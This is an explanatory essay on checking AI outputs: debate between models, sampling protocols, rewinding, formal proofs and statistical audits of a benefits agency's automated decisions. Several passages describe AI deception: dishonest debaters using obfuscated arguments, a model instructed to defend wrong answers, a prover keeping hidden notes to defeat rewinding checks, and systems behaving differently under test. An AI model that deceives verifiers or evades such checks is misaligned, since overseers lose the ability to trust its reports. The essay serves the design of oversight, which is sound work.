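By the early 1990s, researchers had shown that interactive proofs exist for a huge range of computations, including many that would take far too long to repeat. But these proofs work by translating the computation into algebra, so they need an exact description of every step. Nobody has such a description of how an officer decides whether a payment is income. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Each question takes up the officer's time, so a useful method must need few questions. It must also work for any oracle, unlike the classical results.

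### Two models argue and a person decides

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover, so that two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In the benefits case, one model might argue that the claimant earned 21,000 euros and the other 15,000. The first model must then give separate totals for payments 1 to 512 and 513 to 1,024. If these add up to a wrong figure, at least one of them must be wrong. The second model picks one to challenge, the first model splits that one again, and after ten rounds only a single payment is in dispute. The officer judges this payment, and the model that was right about it wins.

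One judgement is then enough to settle a dispute about 1,024 judgements. Irving and his co-authors showed that debaters with unlimited computing power could use the method for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and that the method works with any oracle. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras presented "doubly-efficient" debate, a version for debaters with limited computing power, such as real AI models.

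All of this depends on the second model. If it disputes the wrong half, or has no incentive to expose the error, the first model wins with a false total. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, write that debate has to assume that the two models have the right incentives, that they are equally capable, and that one of them argues for the truth. They find the last assumption particularly worrying. It rests on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the 2018 paper acknowledged may not hold in every setting.

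An honest debater can lose if a dishonest one builds an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It splits this into two smaller claims, that there is no factor in the lower half of the range of possible factors and that there is none in the upper half. The honest debater can quickly test whether the number is prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. It therefore knows that at least one of the smaller claims is false but has no practical way of finding out which. If it guesses at this and every later split, it will almost certainly pick a true claim at some point and lose.

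Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One model breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to say which one is false. The first model has to show that particular probabilities are wrong, which is difficult if it does not know where the flaw is either. The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in these probabilities. An unstable argument can still defeat an honest opponent.

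### Experiments with human and model judges

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with consultancy, where the judge questions a single model. Both human and AI judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultants caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. These results favour debate over listening to one possibly dishonest adviser, but they do not show how often a debate between much more capable models would mislead a judge.

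In practice, a person usually has only one model to question. Zhang and colleagues simulated this situation with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of the person. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, and Haiku could challenge it for up to twelve rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). It accepted 18 (9.1%) when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, but this difference could be due to chance.

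The same pair did worse on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, although nobody had told the larger model to deceive. The smaller model accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of the correct ones, so its acceptance was no sign that an answer was right. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, it accepted 37% of the wrong answers unchanged and 73% of the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a verifier without the necessary knowledge may challenge only the parts it partly understands. In both cases the questioner chose its own questions, and nothing ensured that those questions had any particular chance of exposing an error.

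### Sampling the judgements of a single model

Chen and colleagues looked for a method that gives such an assurance without a second model. No method can do so for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that some computations with an oracle have no interactive proof that takes much less work than the computation itself. If the output depends on every oracle answer, a verifier who skips one may miss the only wrong one.

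Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the method to robust computations. A computation is robust to a share e of errors if changing at most that share of the oracle's answers never changes its output. Suppose a computation uses 1,000 human judgements and is robust to e = 5%. An AI model carries it out, predicting each judgement itself, and reports all the judgements and the result that follows from them. If 50 or fewer of these judgements were wrong, correcting them all would not change the result, so a false result must rest on at least 51 wrong judgements.

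A person who reviews a randomly chosen judgement then has a more than 5% chance of finding it wrong. With e as the failure rate in the spot-check formula, the probability of finding at least one wrong judgement in n samples is at least 1 - (1 - e)^n. Here e is 5%, so the probability is at least 64% with 20 samples (n = 1/e) and at least 99% with 90, however many judgements the computation uses.

In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the model first uses a hash to commit to the full list of questions and answers, as a developer does with training checkpoints. The verifier also needs to know that the judgements on the list lead to the claimed result, since a dishonest model could report correct judgements and a false total. In the benefits case, a computer can redo the addition. For larger computations, the protocol uses a succinct argument, a cryptographic technique that lets the model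 prove in a short exchange that the result follows from the judgements, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the computation.

Sometimes one answer determines the next question. If the officer decides that a payment is income, for instance, the next question may be whether the claimant can deduct travel costs, so one wrong answer can change many later questions. Chen and colleagues require the output to withstand these changes too, and they count an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. The protocol with the hash still needs only about 1/e samples. They also give a protocol that holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, but its number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers.

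Chen and colleagues also have a method for oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial, such as a suitably encoded database. Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so comparing them at one random point will almost certainly reveal a false one. This takes one query and does not require the computation to be robust. It does not help with the officer's payment decisions, because no known polynomial describes them.

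In both cases, the verifier needs a description of the procedure the model is supposed to follow. The agency has one for adding up income. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks whose procedure people cannot write down.

### Restoring the model's earlier state

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hash with rewinding, which is possible only because the prover is a program whose state can be saved and restored. Once the AI model has finished the computation, the verifier saves its state and asks about, say, payment 17. The verifier then restores the saved state and asks about payment 803. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to it. For the verifier, this is as good as if the model had written down every answer in advance.

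The security of hashes rests on assumptions that nobody has proved, which is one reason to avoid them. Guan and colleagues mention recent results found by AI, still under review, that would undermine some assumptions used in cryptography. Rewinding needs none of these assumptions, but it fails completely if the model keeps notes somewhere the verifier does not restore. An agent that can write to a shared file or contact another system during questioning could store the first question there and read it before answering the second.

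Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a simple classifier that guesses the digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. A computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and accepted a digit if more than half of the guesses agreed on it. The verifier had to confirm the result with at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false one. The table gives median results for one run on each of up to 50 images.

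| Oracle answers in the computation | Answers the verifier checked | Time to compute directly | Verifier's time, as a multiple of direct computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 6,976 |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 0.24 ms | 3.97 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17 |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.51 ms | 0.12 |

The number of checks stayed at about 76 however many guesses the computation used, because the robustness stayed at about 31%. The verifier saved time only when the computation used more than roughly seven million oracle answers. That threshold is high because the classifier's guesses were stored in a table and took almost no time to look up. If every answer took an officer several minutes, the method would save time on far smaller computations.

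The prover also took about 60 times as long as direct computation on the larger tasks. Guan and colleagues assumed that saving and restoring the state took no time, although restoring a large AI model before every question would take some. They also selected images for which the smallest computation had a robustness of at least one eighth. They point out that, for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover, using about as many random guesses. The experiment did not include computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, which are the cases where the protocol becomes necessary.

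### Tasks that turn on a single step

How useful these methods are in practice depends on how many real tasks are robust. Suppose the delivery worker really earned 15,000 euros and no payment was larger than 50 euros. To push the total above the limit of 20,000, the system must have wrongly counted more than 100 payments, almost 10% of the file. An officer who reviews 45 random payments then has a 99% chance of finding a mistake. If the file also contains a gift of 6,000 euros from an aunt, wrongly counting that gift is enough to refuse the claim, and a random sample of 45 has only a 4% chance of including it.

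Robustness can differ between cases under the same procedure. In a vote among 100 people, a 70 to 30 majority remains after any 19 people change their votes, while a 51 to 49 majority can be lost if one person does. An officer who does not know the correct result cannot determine from the file alone how robust the case is. The officer can still identify the gift as a payment large enough to decide the case, review it separately and use random samples for the rest.

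Many tasks people would like to delegate are closer to the case with the gift. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If the contract has 100 passages, one false judgement is enough to get a bad contract accepted. Guan and colleagues' example is an AI model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. The answer for one of those laws might depend on a single email.

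Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make such tasks robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional slips by the people who answer, but much less against a dishonest prover, which can put all its false answers on the same passage. If five people judge each of the 100 passages, the prover needs three false answers out of 500 to get a bad passage through. That is 0.6% of the answers, compared with 1% when one person judged each passage. A verifier would have to check about 390 of the 500 for a 99% chance of finding at least one of the false answers. To make the task robust, the procedure would have to let a fault in one passage affect the answers to many other questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise their suggestion and which realistic tasks are robust enough.

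*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) offers a different solution for tasks that are not robust. Whoever provides a judgement digitally signs the question and the answer. The AI model can then prove that its result follows from genuinely signed answers, and the verifier needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. Someone still has to make and sign every judgement the computation uses, so this does not reduce the number of judgements. But an appeal body and an auditor could both rely on the same signed judgements without asking for them again, as long as they trust the signer.

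Signatures also help with privacy. An employer may want to know that medical records support a finding that a worker is fit to work at heights, without seeing the records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that a verifier cannot in general check computations with an oracle while learning nothing about the confidential data, even with much more time. They also prove that debate does not solve this problem. Asking the oracle about a confidential item may mean revealing it. Signed answers make such private checking possible.

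### When the reviewer makes mistakes

All these protocols treat the human answer as correct by definition, but a real officer can get tired or misread a date. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the person as a verifier who sometimes gets the checks wrong.

Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass a check that the reviewer carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the reviewer does so. In the worst case, every check that goes wrong ends in a pass. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most

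1 - c(1 - q).

If the claim fails any check, the reviewer rejects it. Otherwise, the reviewer multiplies these bounds for the checks passed so far and accepts the claim once the product is below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The chance of ever accepting a false claim then stays below that limit, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). Redoing the multiplication is exact but laborious. A shortcut called Freivalds' check multiplies each matrix by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, the full calculation takes a million multiplications, while one check takes at most 30,000. A wrong product passes a check with a probability of at most one half, so five checks reduce the risk to about 3%. If the reviewer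 carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, the risk rises to 3.3%. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, a reviewer who spent the same total effort redoing the whole multiplication would get it right only 93.8% of the time, leaving a risk of up to 6.2%. The comparison depends on the values they assumed for how difficult each task is for a person. When they halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, it also met the 5% limit.

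Many checks have a far smaller chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, for example that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. If only one requirement is violated, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on it. If the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass more than 300 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad one to 5%. Going through the whole list once takes 100 checks and has a 90% chance of finding the violation. A second pass would raise this to 99% if the reviewer's mistakes were independent. Sampling therefore doesn't reduce the work for short lists like this one, where a single violation makes the schedule unacceptable.

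Longer reviews also reject more true claims, because each check is another chance to reject one by mistake. Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which a correct check catches a false claim at least 80% of the time, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check. The aim is to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Only a review with two to eleven checks is guaranteed to meet both limits.

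Zhang and colleagues show that a reviewer can follow up suspicious details without losing the guarantee, as long as the reviewer reserves a fixed share of the checks for random draws from the complete list. The follow-up checks may well find more errors, but only the random draws count towards the calculated risk.

Zhang and colleagues' study had no human participants, so it did not measure c. They cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. A step may be hard to assess without the rest of the argument, and a dishonest model can present accurate information in a confusing way. The value of c would also have to hold in such cases, so an average success rate from cooperative tests would be too optimistic.

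### Letting software check every step

One wrong step can invalidate a whole mathematical proof, but a mathematician can write a proof so precisely that checking its steps requires no human judgement. Lean is a widely used computer language for this purpose. The mathematician states the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the basic assumptions and earlier results. The program checks long proofs as reliably as short ones, whether a person or an AI model wrote them.

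People still have to check that the formal statement says what they meant. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 so that division always produces a result. Lean would therefore accept a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. A mistaken definition can also make the formal version of a famous open problem easy to prove. A reader has to examine the statement and every definition it uses, and confirm that the proof has no added assumptions or gaps. Lean can list the assumptions and mark the gaps automatically. This check is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows the field.

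OpenAI's mathematical results from 2026 show how much the human work of checking proofs can vary. In February the company published its attempts at ten research-level problems that experts had set to test AI. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. According to noze's online article *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper.

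OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented ten more results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that these came with formal versions in Lean. The article by noze reports that the accompanying files described the review status as "agent-reviewed" and that peer review had not yet begun. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. The number of failed attempts does not affect whether a theorem with a complete formal proof is true, but a reader judging a proof in ordinary prose would like to know how often the same model produces convincing arguments that turn out to be wrong.

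If a theorem has a complete Lean proof, specialists can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem announced in the text. They have to read the whole argument when the proof exists only in prose, and judging a few random steps would give them little assurance. If a company published hundreds of prose proofs at once, specialists could read a random selection in full to estimate roughly how many contain errors, but they would not learn whether any particular unread proof is correct.

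## Estimating the error rate from a random sample

Specialists can estimate how many AI-written proofs contain errors by reading a random sample of them. This is a statistical audit, and it works for almost any system that produces many separate outputs, even if nobody can inspect how the system arrived at them.

### From 2,000 claims to an estimate

The benefits agency first has to define an error. If the system correctly refuses a claim but cites the wrong paragraph of the law, one officer might count an error and another might not. The agency should settle such questions before the reviews begin, because otherwise it could lower the measured error rate afterwards by reclassifying disputed cases. It then lists every decision of the year, including claims the system closed without sending a letter, since a claim missing from the list can't be selected. It uses a random number generator to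 draw 2,000 claims from the list. Officers decide each claim from the file without seeing the system's decision, and compare their decisions with the system's only at the end.

Suppose they find 40 wrong decisions. The estimated failure rate p is 40/2,000, or 2%. A different 2,000 claims would have given a slightly different figure, and for a sample of n claims the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 - p)/n).

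The margin of error here is 0.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%. If the agency repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Over the whole year, the interval corresponds to 1,400 to 2,600 wrong decisions. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews, or 4,000 hours of work.

The agency should base its decision on the interval, not just the estimate. If the maximum acceptable failure rate is 3%, the system passes because the whole interval lies below that limit. With a maximum of 2.5%, the audit is inconclusive. *READY or Not*, a 2026 paper on deploying AI agents in companies, applies the same principle by letting an agent qualify only if the lower end of a 95% bound on its success rate reaches the target.

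If the officers find no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is too optimistic. The agency can instead calculate the failure rate that would produce a clean sample of 2,000 only 5% of the time. That rate is about 0.15%, so a clean sample is still compatible with about 150 wrong decisions a year. A fault that affects only two of the 100,000 claims has about a 4% chance of appearing in the sample.

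### Reviewing risky claims more often

The agency may already know where errors are likely. Suppose 10,000 of the claims involve a disability exemption and the system gets 11% of them wrong, compared with 1% of the other 90,000. That makes 1,100 + 900 = 2,000 errors, or 2% overall. In a stratified sample, the agency draws a set number of claims from each group, for example 500 exemption claims and 1,500 others.

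The officers would then expect to find 55 errors in the first group and 15 in the second. Those 70 errors are 3.5% of the sample, which overstates the failure rate because the sample contains too many exemption claims. To correct this, the agency divides each error by the claim's probability of selection. It drew one in 20 exemption claims, so each error among them counts as 20, and one in 60 of the others, so each of those errors counts as 60. The total is 55 × 20 + 15 × 60 = 2,000 errors, or 2% of all claims, as before. The margin of error falls from 0.61 to about 0.53 percentage points. A simple random sample would need nearly 2,700 reviews to be as precise.

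The agency can give each claim its own selection probability instead of using two groups. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with AI-labelled texts. Its method sends an item to a person more often when the human label is hard to predict, and it learns which items those are as the labels come in. It also gives every item a minimum chance of review, which limits how much one error can change the estimate. If the agency reviewed some claims with a probability of only one in 1,000, a single error found among them would count as 1,000 and raise the estimate by a percentage point.

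Financial auditors often weight their samples by money. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates what share of a company's reported money is misstated, so it draws large transactions more often than small ones. An AI system's suspicion scores can also influence which transactions are drawn. If the scores don't predict the misstatements, one of the paper's methods learns to ignore them. The benefits agency could use this approach to estimate what share of its money is paid out wrongly, which may differ greatly from the share of its decisions that are wrong.

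Reviewing only suspicious claims cannot provide an estimate of the overall error rate. If officers review only the exemption claims, the other 90,000 have no chance of being selected, and no weighting can correct for that. Those claims might contain no errors or thousands. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines what auditors can conclude when they deliberately look for hard cases, as testers of AI systems often do with only 10 to 50 examples. These auditors can show that the system performs below a required level on some sufficiently large group of cases. Failing to find such a group supports a claim about the whole system only if their search would eventually have found any that existed.

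### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An auditor who reviews claims one at a time will want to stop once the result looks clear. The usual formula isn't valid in that case, because its 95% confidence level applies to a single calculation on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Each recalculation adds another chance of a misleading result. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who keeps checking a conventional significance test is certain to get a false finding eventually.

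A sequential test allows a look after every claim. Suppose the agency wants to show that its failure rate is below 5% and expects it to be about 2%. The auditor starts with one imaginary euro and bets against a rate of 5% or more. Each correct decision multiplies the money by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

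0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.

If the error rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair, and if the rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. In either case, the chance of ever turning one euro into 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches 20 euros and conclude that the rate is below 5%, with at most a 5% risk of concluding this when it is false.

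This takes 97 claims if the auditor finds no errors, and each error adds about 30 more. If the true rate is 2%, the auditor can expect to finish after roughly 250 reviews. Showing that the rate is below 2.5% would take about 5,400 reviews, even with multipliers chosen for that limit, because 2% and 2.5% are much harder to tell apart.

Election officials use sequential tests to check machine counts of paper ballots. The statistician Philip Stark developed the first methods for these risk-limiting audits, and *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes their first four uses in real elections, in three Californian counties in 2008. Officials first report the machine's subtotals for each batch of ballots. They then draw batches at random, count them by hand and calculate how strongly the comparison supports the reported winner.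 If the evidence is strong enough, they stop. Otherwise they draw more batches, if necessary until they have counted every ballot. If a full hand count would show a different winner, the audit has a high minimum chance, set in advance, of reaching that full count.

Earlier methods calculated how large a sample must be to find at least one error if the announced winner was wrong. Hall and colleagues explain why this is not enough for hand-marked ballots. People and machines will read a few marks differently in almost any large sample, and officials then need to know whether those differences call for a full count. A risk-limiting audit tests whether officials would probably have found more errors if the winner were wrong. Many state laws at the time required auditing a fixed percentage of ballots or precincts but had no sound rule for deciding when to continue, so they did not limit the risk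 of confirming the wrong winner.

Hall and colleagues considered the 2009 methods too complex for routine large-scale use, but several states now run them. After Georgia's primary runoff in June 2026, officials in all 159 counties counted 401 batches by hand, and the result matched the machine count by more than 99.99%, according to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). The state also published the machine tallies, which anyone can check against a hash that an official posted as the audit began. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) describes how ten employees rolled ten-sided dice on a livestream to generate the random number used to select the batches for the audit of the 3 November 2026 election.

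Texas began its first risk-limiting audit the same month. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reports that it covers a Senate race won by nearly 1.2 million of about 10 million votes. An audit can usually stop early when the margin is this wide, for the same reason that the benefits agency needs far fewer reviews to show an error rate below 5% than one below 2.5%.

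The agency would find two parts of this procedure hard to copy. The first is the trustworthy paper record that *RiLACS* (2021), a paper on the statistics of election audits, stresses is necessary. The agency's equivalent is the claimant's original documents, so its officers must not rely on a summary that the system wrote. The second is the full hand count, because counties can count every ballot if they have to, but the agency cannot spend 50,000 hours redoing every claim. It needs another response to weak evidence, such as holding back automated refusals until the audit supports them.

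Sequential methods are now common in research on AI outputs. Gao and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that remains valid however often the auditor checks it, so the auditor can stop as soon as it is narrow enough. They tested it on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. To get an interval ten percentage points wide, they needed about 870 human labels on average, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, auditors who searched for weak spots sometimes reached a sound conclusion after only 20 observations. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses sequential tests to compare how a system treats different groups.

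### Using AI labels without trusting them

The agency could also have a second AI system check all 100,000 claims. This costs little, but the checker makes mistakes of its own, so the share of claims it flags is not a reliable failure rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the AI labels. In its simplest form,

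estimate = human error rate in the sample + w × (AI flag rate for all claims - AI flag rate in the sample).

The weight w determines how much the AI labels influence the result. Suppose the checker flags 4.0% of all claims and 4.2% of the sample (84 of 2,000). The officers find errors in 40 of the sampled claims, or 2.0%, and the checker flagged 32 of those. The sample seems to contain slightly more problem cases than the full caseload, so the formula lowers the officers' estimate. With w = 1, it gives 2.0% - 0.2% = 1.8%.

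For any fixed w, the estimate is right on average even if the AI labels are biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. But a poor choice of w can make it less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. In this example, the checker disagrees with the officers on 60 of the 2,000 claims, so using its labels with w set to 1 adds more noise than it removes. The best w is the covariance between the human and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels, which is about 0.38 here.

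| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.0% | 0.61 |
| With AI labels, w = 1 | 1.8% | 0.75 |
| With AI labels, w = 0.38 | 1.9% | 0.52 |

With the best weight, the 2,000 reviews give an estimate as precise as about 2,800 reviews would without AI labels, even though the checker misses a fifth of the errors and raises more false alarms than correct ones. A better checker would improve precision further, but the agency has to measure the checker's quality before relying on that gain. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat AI labels as correct when they plan a study will choose too small a sample. The officers' sample must also come from the same caseload as the AI labels, because a correction learned from last year's claims may be wrong for this year's.

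### Where another human label helps most

An agency that runs several benefit schemes may want a separate failure rate for each. Reviewing the same number of claims in every scheme is simple, but some schemes need more reviews than others. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, measure the difficulty of a task by how much the human answers still vary after the best use of the AI predictions. By a rule that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, the number of labels should be proportional to

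√(importance × difficulty / cost per label).

If two schemes are equally important and equally expensive to review, but one is nine times as difficult, it should get three times as many reviews.

Because the agency does not know the difficulties in advance, Ye and colleagues start with three labels per task and update each task's estimated difficulty after every further label. They also give extra weight to any task whose difficulty is still uncertain, so that a few lucky early results do not lead them to neglect it. On synthetic data with 100 tasks, this method achieved the same error as equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%.

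The method had less room to improve on equal allocation in the real survey. With 2,000 labels, equal allocation scored 36% worse than the ideal allocation on the synthetic tasks, but only about 10% worse on the survey. The AI model had also given every respondent the same answer to 21 of the 68 survey questions, which made its predictions useless for those questions. Even compared with equal allocation and no AI predictions, the method saved at most 6.9% of the labels on the survey. An agency can therefore expect large savings only if its schemes differ greatly in difficulty, importance or cost.

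The auditor must also decide whether to send each claim to an officer, to the AI checker, or to the checker first and then perhaps to an officer. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines this choice with a sequential test between two possible failure rates. After each AI verdict, the method compares the information a human label would add with the cost of getting it. The test stops once the accumulated evidence clearly favours one rate.

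In numerical experiments by Ham and colleagues, the method cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI when they varied the price of human review, and up to 39% less when they reduced the permitted error. The savings were small when human review was very cheap or very expensive, because one of the two was then nearly always the better choice. The method requires knowing how often each AI verdict is right, so an agency would first have officers and the checker label the same pilot sample. Ham and colleagues also point to older medical research on verification bias. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients with a positive screening result, they miss the illnesses that the screening overlooked, and calculations based on their results have to allow for this.

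Some systems limit errors in individual verdicts by escalating uncertain cases. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI judge searches the web for more information when its confidence is too low. If its confidence is still too low after the search, it gives no verdict and flags the case for a person. The method uses cases with known answers to set how confident the judge must be, so that the error rate among the verdicts it gives very probably stays below a chosen limit. The limit does not cover the flagged cases, and the study included no human review of them.

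### When the reviewers are wrong

So far, the officers in the sample have always been right. Suppose instead that they misjudge 5% of claims, whether the system's decision was correct or not. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a formula for the rate that an imperfect judge will report:

observed rate = false alarm rate + (detection rate - false alarm rate) × true rate.

With a true error rate of 2%, a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 95%, the observed error rate is 5% + 90% × 2% = 6.8%. In the sample of 2,000, the officers find 38 of the 40 real errors but also reject 98 of the 1,960 correct decisions. The audit would report more than three times the true error rate. Without false alarms, missed errors would lower the estimate only to 1.9%. When errors are rare, false alarms distort the estimate much more than missed errors do, because there are many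 more correct decisions to misjudge.

If the agency knows how often its officers are wrong, it can reverse the formula: (6.8% - 5%)/90% = 2%. But a small mistake about the false alarm rate changes the result considerably. Assuming 4% instead of 5% gives a corrected rate of 3.1%, and assuming 6% gives 0.9%. It is more reliable to have a second officer examine the 136 rejected decisions, which takes 68 hours. If the second officer also errs 5% of the time, independently of the first, about 41 rejections remain and the estimate is again close to 2%.

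Feng and colleagues developed the formula for AI judges. People label a small set of outputs to measure the judge's false alarm and detection rates, and the judge then labels a much larger set. Their test certifies a model only if its failure rate appears below the limit after allowing for uncertainty about the judge. With 100 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, this allowance made the test noticeably weaker than it would have been if the judge's rates were known exactly. If the judge is poor, the agency is better off using the human labels alone.

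Elections provide good evidence about reviewer error, because officials can count disputed ballots again. In 2026, Wyoming required its counties to hand count 5% of the ballots in certain races. Wyoming Public Media's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that all ten discrepancies in Campbell County were mistakes by the hand counters. Pennsylvania's 2024 audit found seven discrepancies in 55 batches. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* explains that such differences usually come from counting mistakes or unclear marks.

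Judging a benefit claim is harder than reading a ballot, so officers will probably disagree more often. Even the same person may answer differently the second time. In the survey that Ye and colleagues used, when people answered the same questions in a later round, their average agreement with their earlier answers was 0.817 on a scale where 1 is identical. People may have good reason to change their survey answers, so this figure is weak evidence of how consistently officers apply a rule. An agency can measure its own officers' consistency by mixing some claims they have already reviewed into a later sample without telling them.

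The assumed quality of human review can also determine whether a system passes. *READY or Not* examines agents that handle the cases they are confident about and send the rest to people. There, assuming a higher human success rate let the agents keep more cases, including ones they handled less reliably. Some agents then failed a test on 375 new cases, though they would have passed if the assumed rate had been lower. An agent that sent every case to a person would pass automatically if the assumed human success rate met the target.

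### After the audit

An audit describes the system as it was when it produced the sampled decisions. Suppose the agency audits the first half of the year and finds a failure rate of 2%. In July, a software update raises the rate to 6%. The audit is still correct for the first half, but the agency can't learn of the increase from it. Gao and colleagues' guarantee allows the auditor to stop at any time, but it also assumes that the cases and human labels keep following the same pattern. Shekhar and colleagues similarly note that nobody knows in advance how accurate AI tools for auditors will be in a new accounting period.

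The agency could spread its 2,000 reviews over the year, or about 38 a week. At a failure rate of 2%, the officers would find about three errors every four weeks, compared with about nine after the update. The change would probably become noticeable within a month or two, although four weeks of reviews would be too few for a precise new estimate. The agency should also record which version of the system made each decision and start a new estimate after every major update, since combining results from the two versions would hide the change.

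Some systems behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. An AI model might similarly recognise an invented claim by its unusual wording or lack of a real case number, and handle it more carefully than a genuine one. Sampling real decisions the system has already made avoids this problem, provided the usual conditions for a spot-check hold. Test cases are still useful for rare situations, but their results do not estimate the failure rate in normal use.

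Even an accurate and recent estimate of the error rate does not correct the wrong decisions in individual cases. A risk-limiting audit can confirm the winner of an election and leave some miscounted votes uncorrected, because they do not change who takes office. But a wrong refusal matters to the claimant however low the overall error rate is, and most wrong refusals lie outside the sample. If 25 of the 40 errors in the sample involve the same exemption, the agency can search the caseload for other claims with that exemption, but claimants with less common problems will still have to appeal.

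## Challenging a system through the pattern of its decisions

A claimant who appeals usually has only her own file to argue from. That is enough to show that the system misread her payslip, but it is little help in showing that the system treats people like her more harshly, because each decision may look defensible by itself. Suppose the benefits agency's system also flags claims for fraud investigation. If it flags hers, the officer can truthfully cite her irregular income, her high rent or a late form. A statistical challenge would compare her treatment with that of other claimants, but the people who bring one, unlike the agency's own auditors, usually start without the data.

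### Could the difference be chance?

The challengers first need decisions to compare. They can ask the agency for records, collect letters from claimants, obtain data through a lawsuit or, if they have access to the system, submit cases to it themselves. Then they choose two groups and an outcome.

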